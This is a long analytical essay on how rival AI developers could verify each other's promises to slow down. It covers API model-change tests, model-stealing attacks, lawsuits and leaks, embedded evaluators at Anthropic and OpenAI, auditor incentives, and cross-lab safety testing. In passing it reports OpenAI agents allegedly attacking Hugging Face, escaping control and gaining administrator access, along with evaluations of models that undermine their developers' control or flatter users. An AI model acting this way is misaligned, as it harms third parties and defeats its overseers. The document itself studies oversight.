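A release proves that a model exists, but it can come months after training ends. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three recent models that Anthropic had not released. Training ended in July for the first, in August or September for the second, and in September or October for the third. METR published its findings on 5 November, so the first model had existed for at least three months. If Anthropic had promised a rival in June not to finish any such model before the end of the year, the rival could not have detected the violation from release dates.

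The public models also gave an incomplete picture of Anthropic's pace. Anthropic had reported progress 1.7 times as fast as before, while METR estimated 1.9 times because it included the unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). That difference is well within METR's margin of error (1.5 to 2.8). But as thezvi points out, someone who saw only the public models could argue that Mythos was an isolated jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. The unreleased models ruled that out. METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report of August with the private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

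### Has the model behind an interface changed?

Developers sell access to their models through interfaces (APIs) that let a customer's program send a prompt and get text back. A developer that had promised not to release a stronger model could offer it under an old model's name, so rivals have a reason to test whether the model under that name has changed.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical problem. A tester who wants to compare June with September proceeds as follows:

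1. In each month, the tester sends the same 25 prompts about ten times each and keeps the first 50 tokens of every answer.
2. For each prompt, a program counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. It averages this count over pairs from June (A), pairs from September (B) and pairs with one answer from each month (C).
3. The distance between the two sets is A + B − 2C. If the model has not changed, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If answers from the same month match in 12 positions on average, but answers from different months match in only 9, the distance is 6.
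4. The program shuffles the answers between the two months many times and recalculates the distance. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, it reports a change.

With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the test had a median detection rate of 77 percent when a provider had rounded a model's weights to save memory or added a hidden watermark. It caught every swap between two different models except within Meta's Llama family, where it caught about three in four. The researchers then checked 31 commercial interfaces that sold access to Llama models and found that 11 gave answers inconsistent with the weights Meta had published. Each check cost less than a dollar.

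Later tests are cheaper and more sensitive. Some interfaces return the log probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" ten times, average each token's log probability and compare the averages with earlier ones. This can detect a single step of fine-tuning. But only 23 percent of the interfaces they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, return log probabilities.

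*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model from its output text alone. The method searches for prompts on which the model's most likely first tokens are tied. Even at the interface's lowest randomness setting, the model's first token on these prompts varies, but a tiny change to the weights can break the tie and make the model give the same token every time. The test sends five such prompts three times each. If two tokens are tied on each prompt, an unchanged model has a one-in-four chance of giving the same token all three times on any one prompt, but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so on all five.

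| Test | What the tester needs | Answers per check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Earlier answers or the weights | 250, up to 50 tokens each | Catches a median of 77% of altered models, with 5% false alarms |
| Chauvin and colleagues (probabilities) | Probabilities from the interface | 10, one token each | Rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one 92% of the time |
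| Chauvin and colleagues (tied tokens) | Earlier answers | 15, one token each | The same, 90% of the time |
| *API-TAIL* (2026) | The weights | 200, up to 400 tokens each | Catches a model that answers 10% of requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with at most 6.9% false alarms |

Even a real change is weak evidence of a broken promise, because providers often change what they serve. The tied-token test found lasting changes at 8 of 53 interfaces in 23 days, a rate of more than two a year per interface. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected the name of one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Output can also change when the model has not. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks and affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. A rival running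 a weekly test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would also get two or three false alarms a year from an interface that never changed.

*API-TAIL* addresses the related problem of a provider sending only some requests to a different model. Honest providers choose different randomness settings, repetition penalties and system prompts, which shift all the answers together. A substitute model produces individual answers that would be very unlikely to come from the advertised model. The method therefore corrects for the overall shift, then counts the remaining outliers. When Gao and colleagues' test allowed for these honest differences, it could not detect a substitute that answered 10 percent of 200 requests.

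However, the method needs the weights of the advertised model, so rivals cannot use it on a closed one. It also has trouble detecting substitution between closely related models. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, the method caught none of the substitutions at 10 percent and 7 percent of them at 25 percent. A developer that secretly replaced a model with its successor might be as hard to catch.

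The developer may also suspect that certain accounts are testing it and keep sending them the old model. To avoid detection, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic. Passing a test also proves little. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared resellers' answers with those from the official interfaces and found that one reseller's GPT-5 was distinguishable from OpenAI's. But it notes that passing does not certify that a reseller serves the real model, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

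The tied-token test also failed on two models whose interface hid their reasoning, because the tester never saw the first token. Several frontier developers hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so this test may not work on the models that matter most to rivals.

### Size and ancestry

For a time, outsiders could measure a closed model's width, which is one part of its size. The last layer of a language model turns a list of h numbers, where h is the width, into a score for every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more. Because each set of scores is computed from only h numbers, at most h sets can be linearly independent. A tester who collects more than h sets can therefore find h by counting the independent ones. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used this method to find that two older OpenAI models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048,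 and recovered their entire last layers for under $20. OpenAI had approved the work, and both OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

A model's width is only a rough guide to its size. Mistral's open models Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B both have a width of 4,096, but the first has about 7 billion parameters and the second about 47 billion. Width also doesn't show how much compute went into training.

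Rivals may also want to know whether a developer trained its model on another model's answers. This practice, called distillation, can make a cheap training run much more productive. One sign of it is a model that gives the wrong name for itself. In late 2024, DeepSeek's V3 model often identified itself as ChatGPT. DeepSeek may have trained it on ChatGPT's answers, but V3 could also have learned the name from the large amount of ChatGPT text already on the web.

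Statistical similarity between two models' answers also can't establish whether one model descends from the other. Gao and colleagues measured a distance of 0.03 between Meta's Llama-3 8B and the version that Perplexity served under that name. They found the same distance between Llama-3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, while two successive OpenAI models were surprisingly far apart. A developer that sees suspicious bulk requests in its own customer logs has better evidence, but outsiders can't check those logs.

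### Leaks, lawsuits and official inquiries

Leaks to the press can reveal things that leave no other trace, often before anyone will confirm them. The *New York Post* was the first to report that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating AI companies, and it said the inquiry had been under way for months. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that a spokesperson confirmed the investigation on 30 September but gave no details, so readers could not check the rest of the leak. A leak about a secret training run would probably be harder to confirm, because the company would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

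An agency can demand documents that no rival could get. In mid-October the FTC sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It wanted documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and planned to subpoena other organisations later. The inquiry had begun in the summer, so the agency took months to demand documents. It does not have to publish the answers.

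California moved faster and disclosed more. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, that the state's attorney general opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, and that he sued on 16 November. According to his office, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the complaint also alleges some agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. A competitor would have had almost no other way to learn about those failures, though no court has tested the allegations.

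Even with a subpoena, California got little from OpenAI. Its complaint says the company responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to address the incidents and has published detailed reports. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office still doesn't know the full scope of the problem because the company hasn't answered its detailed questions. A competitor relying on this case would have waited four months for an incomplete account. The case also concerns security failures, which are easier to notice than a quiet training run. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* adds that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late,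 in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

Evidence can take years to emerge in private lawsuits. In June 2025 a federal judge's ruling in a copyright case described how Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books in 2021 and 2022 to build a library that it also used for training. Such a finding is reliable because it rests on internal records and testimony, but this one came about three years after the last downloads. Courts also often let companies keep trade secrets under seal, so the details a competitor most wants may never become public.

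### Where observation becomes theft

Much of this monitoring is lawful in the United States. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company may not acquire a secret by improper means, which include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy. The Act does not count reverse engineering or independent discovery as improper. A company may therefore read a rival's adverts and papers, and may normally buy access to its models and study the answers. It may not pay the rival's engineers to describe a training run, or press a newly hired engineer for secrets from her old job. A company that receives leaked documents directly is in a very different position from one that reads about the leak in a newspaper, because it can be liable for acquiring a secret it knows came from a breach of duty.

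The legal boundary is less clear for determined observation from outside. In 1970 a federal appeals court, applying Texas law, ruled against photographers who had taken pictures of an unfinished DuPont chemical plant from an aircraft for a client they refused to name. The court considered their method improper even though they had not trespassed. Using satellite images that anyone can buy is probably legally safer. In 2020 another appeals court held that using a program to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, although anyone could look up a single quote. Interface terms may also forbid reverse engineering, so a company that probed a rival's model as Carlini and colleagues did, but without permission, might break its contract with the rival.

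### Why an accusation proves little to others

Suppose a developer concludes from such traces that its rival has cheated and complains to a regulator or to the other parties to the deal. Whoever receives the complaint knows that the accuser is a competitor and might gain from an investigation or from an excuse to drop its own restraint.

Others also don't know how many traces the accuser checked. A company that watches 20 independent traces, each with a 5 percent chance of looking suspicious when nothing is wrong, has a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one false alarm. If it reports only the suspicious one, the evidence looks much stronger than it is. Even a trace chosen in advance may not persuade anyone. If others initially see a 10 percent chance of cheating, and the trace appears in 60 percent of cases of cheating and 20 percent of cases of compliance, finding it raises their estimate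 to only 25 percent.

Outsiders can't easily repeat the observation behind a rival's accusation. By the time they look, the accused developer may have changed the interface again, and the accuser may be unwilling to say who told it about the training run. A neutral group could solve part of this by testing every developer's interfaces on a fixed schedule and publishing all the results, so that nobody could select the suspicious ones. It still couldn't see unreleased models. To refute the accusation, the accused developer would have to open its internal records, which it would be reluctant to show to the competitor that made the complaint.

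## Can outside auditors tell rivals what they need to know?

A developer that refuses to open its records to a competitor may still open them to an outsider who reports back. Lenders, for example, rely on an auditor's opinion of a company's accounts without seeing its ledgers. AI companies usually call such outsiders evaluators or assessors. Until recently, most tested a finished model shortly before release, which reveals little about how the company behaved earlier. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

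In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, the company listed what an evaluator needs. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) summarises the four conditions:

- **Expertise.** The evaluator can measure what a model is able to do and notice when a test has gone wrong, for example because the model only pretends to share its developer's aims.
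- **Independence.** The evaluator holds no shares in the company and does not depend on it for money or operations.
- **Access.** The evaluator sees how the company trained the model and how its safeguards work, as well as the model itself.
- **Freedom to publish.** The evaluator can report its observations without prior restriction.

A rival needs an evaluator who is skilled and independent, has enough access to the developer's work, and is free to publish the findings. A skilled and independent evaluator who sees only the released model cannot know about a secret training run. If the evaluator sees everything but needs the developer's approval to publish, rivals will learn only what the developer is willing to share.

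### Whose rule does the auditor check?

Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it expects embedded evaluators to check that a company is keeping its safety commitments. So far this has meant checking each company against a policy the company wrote for itself.

METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just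 below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

In its May review, METR (2026) had already concluded that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and questions that were too coarse. The review helps a rival judge how far to trust Anthropic's account of itself, but not how Anthropic compares with other developers.

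Auditors can compare rivals only against a shared rule that specifies how to measure compliance. Suppose two developers agree to stop if AI speeds up their progress by more than 1.5 times. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's main estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, but it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if the data include other laboratories' models. Two honest auditors with the same records could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic had to stop.

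The closest thing to a common audit is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about its monitoring and pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each participant and then one public report on all of them. It plans to repeat the exercise at intervals rather than when a model is released, so a company could not avoid it by keeping its best model unreleased. But the participants approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR assessed risk, as the companies had not agreed on a rule for it to check.

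### What Anthropic gave METR

Evaluators used to publish on the developer's terms. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a standard confidentiality agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its post (METR, 2026). Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that in October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared that trade secrets would leak. One person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information companies want to protect is often what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

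Anthropic's terms of 15 October gave auditors much more access. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools on a par with Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic staff can talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The terms exclude customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers, and that METR walls off the six from their colleagues. The precaution matters because METR also works with OpenAI.

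Anthropic is building three tiers of access:

| Tier | Who is in it | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| 2 | Nobody named yet | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| 3 | METR | Similar to an employee's | The same as tier 2 |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, and Anthropic may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. The consultancy Accenture is also an evaluator, but has more limited access than METR.

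Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted information. A rival would therefore know that something was missing and whether METR objected.

Anthropic compares the scheme to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that large banks get teams of examiners and decades of tested procedure, while six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his point. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers had a total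 of six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Six people might still be enough to check whether a company has started a large training run, which takes far less reading than judging whether its models are safe.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September Sam Altman had matched Anthropic's pledge of embedded evaluators with employee-like access. OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They cover four organisations, each with its own terms:

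| Assessor | What it examines | Time and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can talk to | Two reports, in which OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
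| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models | A report, after redaction, with no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers on site, using Goodfire's own analysis tools | Lessons as the work proceeds, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

thezvi, who quotes the terms at length, adds that METR will choose its own priorities within the one run. A second, broader METR assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two agreeing what it should cover.

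Under an unusual rule, Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests that the information is correct or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a team had used a restricted model during a promised waiting period, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm this or find the evidence elsewhere. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company early notice of what an employee has revealed.

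OpenAI may redact the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. The non-profit Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved and which it declined, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. Apollo also has the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, and calls this right an essential part of the deal in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

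### Does this meet Altman's pledge?

Transluce itself wrote that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. The critics cite several restrictions:

- None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made this point in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.
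- OpenAI decides in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks only two of the four can really talk to staff at all.
- OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
- The questions are narrow. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task is smaller than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

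METR wrote in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. OpenAI's terms fall well short of that. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed consider the terms a retreat from Altman's promise.

OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, wrote that assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing. OpenAI also points to the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Accord requires an external auditor by the end of December but not employee-like access, so OpenAI could comply and still fall short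 of what Altman promised.

The most serious gap for a rival is that, as thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If OpenAI had promised a competitor to pause a training run, Apollo could complete its four months and publish an excellent report on deceptive models without checking whether the run had stopped. Widening the scope to include such checks would be easier than fixing a shortage of access, but OpenAI would have to agree.

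### What deep access found at Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research gives the best idea of what an auditor can find. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR.

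thezvi lists what METR could use. It had test scores for unreleased models, the history of efficiency gains in training, measures of training compute, staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key employees on agreed topics that left out the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information as too sensitive. Staff who used the most capable internal model told the company they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express, but METR found such self-reports hard to interpret.

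METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so a competitor watching Anthropic's data centres by satellite would have missed it, however good the images were. METR's best guess was that AI assistance accounted for most of the acceleration, about 80 percent according to Lorica.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow further progress. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR kept its main conclusions but acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. Its own view of what might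 slow progress had changed several times as it learned more.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was warning about. This is a fair argument for withholding the causes of the acceleration. It applies much less to whether a company kept a promise, because a competitor learns nothing about how to train a model from the statement that no run above the limit took place.

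The study began before the embedded-evaluator scheme, and McCandlish calls the two separate. Under the October terms, Anthropic could redact only within its predefined categories. That limit might not have kept much of this evidence from being redacted, because Anthropic describes information about compute and training as commercially sensitive.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor with full access may still keep quiet to please the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. A 1996 court order had required factories there with a high potential to pollute to hire an auditor every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

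The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories over two years. They picked 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed several things at once:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
3. Technicians went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditor's measurements.
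4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

Technicians also took measurements at factories under the old system and found that 59 percent of readings for particulates (fine dust from chimneys) broke the legal limit. Auditors there had reported only 7 percent. Many of the auditors' false readings fell just under the limit. If every violation the auditors reported was real, then 52 of every 93 clean reports were false. A reader who knew the overall violation rate and saw a clean report should have lowered the chance of a violation only from 59 to 56 percent.

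Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

These numbers illustrate how auditors' incentives could affect a deal between AI developers. Suppose an auditor would find 90 percent of violations. If it reported only 7 of every 59 that it found, as in Gujarat, the catch rate would be about 11 percent. In the earlier calculation, that was barely enough to deter cheating in a patient industry and far below the 67 percent needed near the end of a race. If the auditor concealed 80 percent fewer violations, it would report about 82 percent of them, and the catch rate would rise to 74 percent. AI evaluators are probably much more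 honest than Gujarat's factory auditors were, partly because many are non-profits that care about safety. But the calculation shows that honest reporting can matter as much as access.

AI developers choose their own evaluators, as in the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, but not every evaluator takes payment. METR does its assessments for free, although developers give it access to models and computing credits. Transluce also refuses payment, but OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs. Goodfire's independence is less clear. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

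Accenture has the most obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic pays it directly to work as an evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up the field. The two have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator.

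Evaluators may be influenced more by the need for access than by money. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's permission to return, and METR or Apollo would lose much of its ability to do its work if a frontier laboratory withdrew access. A central fund would not solve this unless developers also gave up the right to choose their evaluators, for example by letting a jointly financed body assign them for fixed terms.

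Assigning auditors at random would be difficult while so few organisations are qualified. Having a second auditor repeat a sample of the work seems easier. METR and Accenture are both evaluating Anthropic, so one could re-check some of the other's findings from the same records. This works better for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a job used more than 10^26 FLOP, than for judgments about risk, where two competent evaluators may honestly disagree and nobody can measure the true value.

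### Levels of assurance

Financial auditors distinguish between two levels of assurance. A full audit gives reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of serious errors. A cheaper review gives limited assurance, with the accountant reporting only that nothing came to light to suggest a problem. A rival AI developer that mistook a review for a full audit would trust its conclusion too much.

Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose a similar scale for AI in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Its four AI Assurance Levels run from audits of particular systems over a limited time to continuous verification that could withstand deception by the developer. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The higher levels need technical work first.

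Verifying a promise between rivals calls for an audit near the top of that scale, because the developer under audit may be trying to cheat. Existing audits fall far short of that. After an early review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR acknowledged that its methods would not be robust against a developer that tried to game them. Most of what METR sees still comes from the company, so it cannot show that the records are complete.

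Standards for evaluators are at an earlier stage. The AI Evaluator Forum has published minimum operating conditions, called AEF-1, and Transluce will use them to document the conditions under which it worked at OpenAI. If every evaluator did the same, a rival could at least see whether two reports were based on comparable access. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

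Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028, though California's SB 53 does not require an outside audit. A legal requirement would prevent a company from ending its audits when the findings became uncomfortable. It would not guarantee honest reports, since Gujarat's auditors misreported even though the law required their audits. Honesty will depend largely on who selects and pays the auditors. If the audits test each developer against its own framework, rivals will learn whether it kept its promises, but the developer will still be able to change those promises.

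### What a competitor learns from a report today

If OpenAI had agreed in September to slow down alongside Anthropic, it would have learned from METR's report of 5 November that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before, that more compute was not the reason, and that Anthropic had stronger models than the public knew of. It would have learned far less from job adverts or power meters. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that Amodei published his call for a slower pace in the middle of METR's study.

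OpenAI would not have learned whether Anthropic had broken a promise. An acceleration that began months earlier does not rule out an honest decision to slow down afterwards, and the plausible range, from 1.3 to 3, is too wide to show a modest change of pace within a few weeks. Most of the evidence that might have settled the question was redacted.

A weekly check of the cluster's job records would be more useful to a rival. The results could fit on one page, along with a list of what the company had refused to show. METR's six staff at Anthropic probably already have enough access to write most of that page. But the companies have not agreed on a run size or dates, so METR would have nothing to compare the records against.

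Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI run into January, and Apollo's four months run into spring. Both are too slow for a rival waiting to start its own training run.

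## Can compliance be confirmed without exposing trade secrets?

Job records that would show whether a developer had started a large run would also show a rival how the developer works. Arms inspectors face the same difficulty, and Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that it is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. In their model, a deal requires monitoring that reveals enough to probably catch a cheater, but not so much that the monitoring side gains a large military advantage. An inspector who visits a base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. If all monitoring is either too weak or too revealing, no deal is possible, even when both sides would benefit from one.

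After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections although it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the world that Iraq had disarmed, and this contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed weaknesses in its forces, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful arms limits of that period covered only large warships, which countries could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help.

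Rivals can largely check from outside whether an AI developer has kept a promise not to build a data centre or release a model. To check promises about training and internal use, they need access to the company.

A leak could also damage a deal. In the earlier example of a patient industry, where the payoff per period was 3 for complying and 1 for racing, an 11 percent chance of detection was enough to deter cheating. Suppose that inspecting a competitor teaches a developer methods that raise its own payoff from racing to 2.5. It would then lose less if the deal collapsed, so deterring it from cheating would take a 44 percent chance of detection. If its payoff from racing rose above 3, it would do better by leaving the deal.

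Developers have some protection that states lack, because they can sue competitors that misuse their secrets. But a court can't undo what a competitor's engineers have learned, and damages paid years later would not restore a lead of a few months.

### What an inspection could give away

| Secret | Evidence that contains it | Value to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture (how the parts of a model fit together) | Saved models, snapshots of chip memory | Copying a more efficient design |
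| Training methods | Code, settings, training histories | Reaching the same ability with less compute |
| Data | Training histories, staff's questions to the model | Finding or imitating the most useful sources |
| Spare capacity | Job records for every chip | Knowing how soon the company could start a run or launch a product |

The best evidence that a developer has kept a commitment not to do something is an account of nearly all its chips. That account also reveals the most, because it shows how many chips are spare.

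Inspectors also have secrets to protect. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. A developer that saw the questions in advance could also train its model to pass the test.

### Testing each other's public models

Rivals can avoid some of these problems by testing only the models they already sell. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in June and early July 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models through the interface that customers use. Each also relaxed some external filters that would have blocked the other's tests.

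*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The testers left out the flagship o3-pro because it did not work with their tools, and they could not use tests that read a model's private reasoning. An AI agent based on Claude held long simulated conversations with each model. Another copy of Claude then graded the conversations, usually with the tested model's identity hidden.

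No model from either company was egregiously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 often matched or outperformed Anthropic's best public models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with clearly harmful requests and usually needed little pretext to do so. Every model except o3 flattered users or agreed with them too easily to some degree.

OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a system's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were generally easier to trick into ignoring their safety training than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false answers, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often and made more things up. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions, since each company knew its own models better than its rival's.

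The exercise shows that competitors can find real faults in each other's products and publish them, but it could not have verified a promise about a hidden model. When the two companies published their results on 27 August, the tests had not covered OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5. OpenAI had launched it in early August, so some version probably existed while Anthropic was testing, but Anthropic had no access to it.

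OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a more formal version in 2026. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes a legally binding agreement that would give each company access to the other's commercial models and bar both from keeping data from the tests. The original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, seems to place the talks before the summer's security incidents, so it is unclear whether the talks continued. If the ban on keeping data covered the models' answers, it would also rule out the easiest check for a swapped model, which compares old answers with new ones.

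Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Elon Musk has proposed that the leading American companies and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models before release. This would cover unreleased models, but it would also give every competitor an early look at them. A company could still leave out a model intended only for its own staff.

### A person who passes on only the answer

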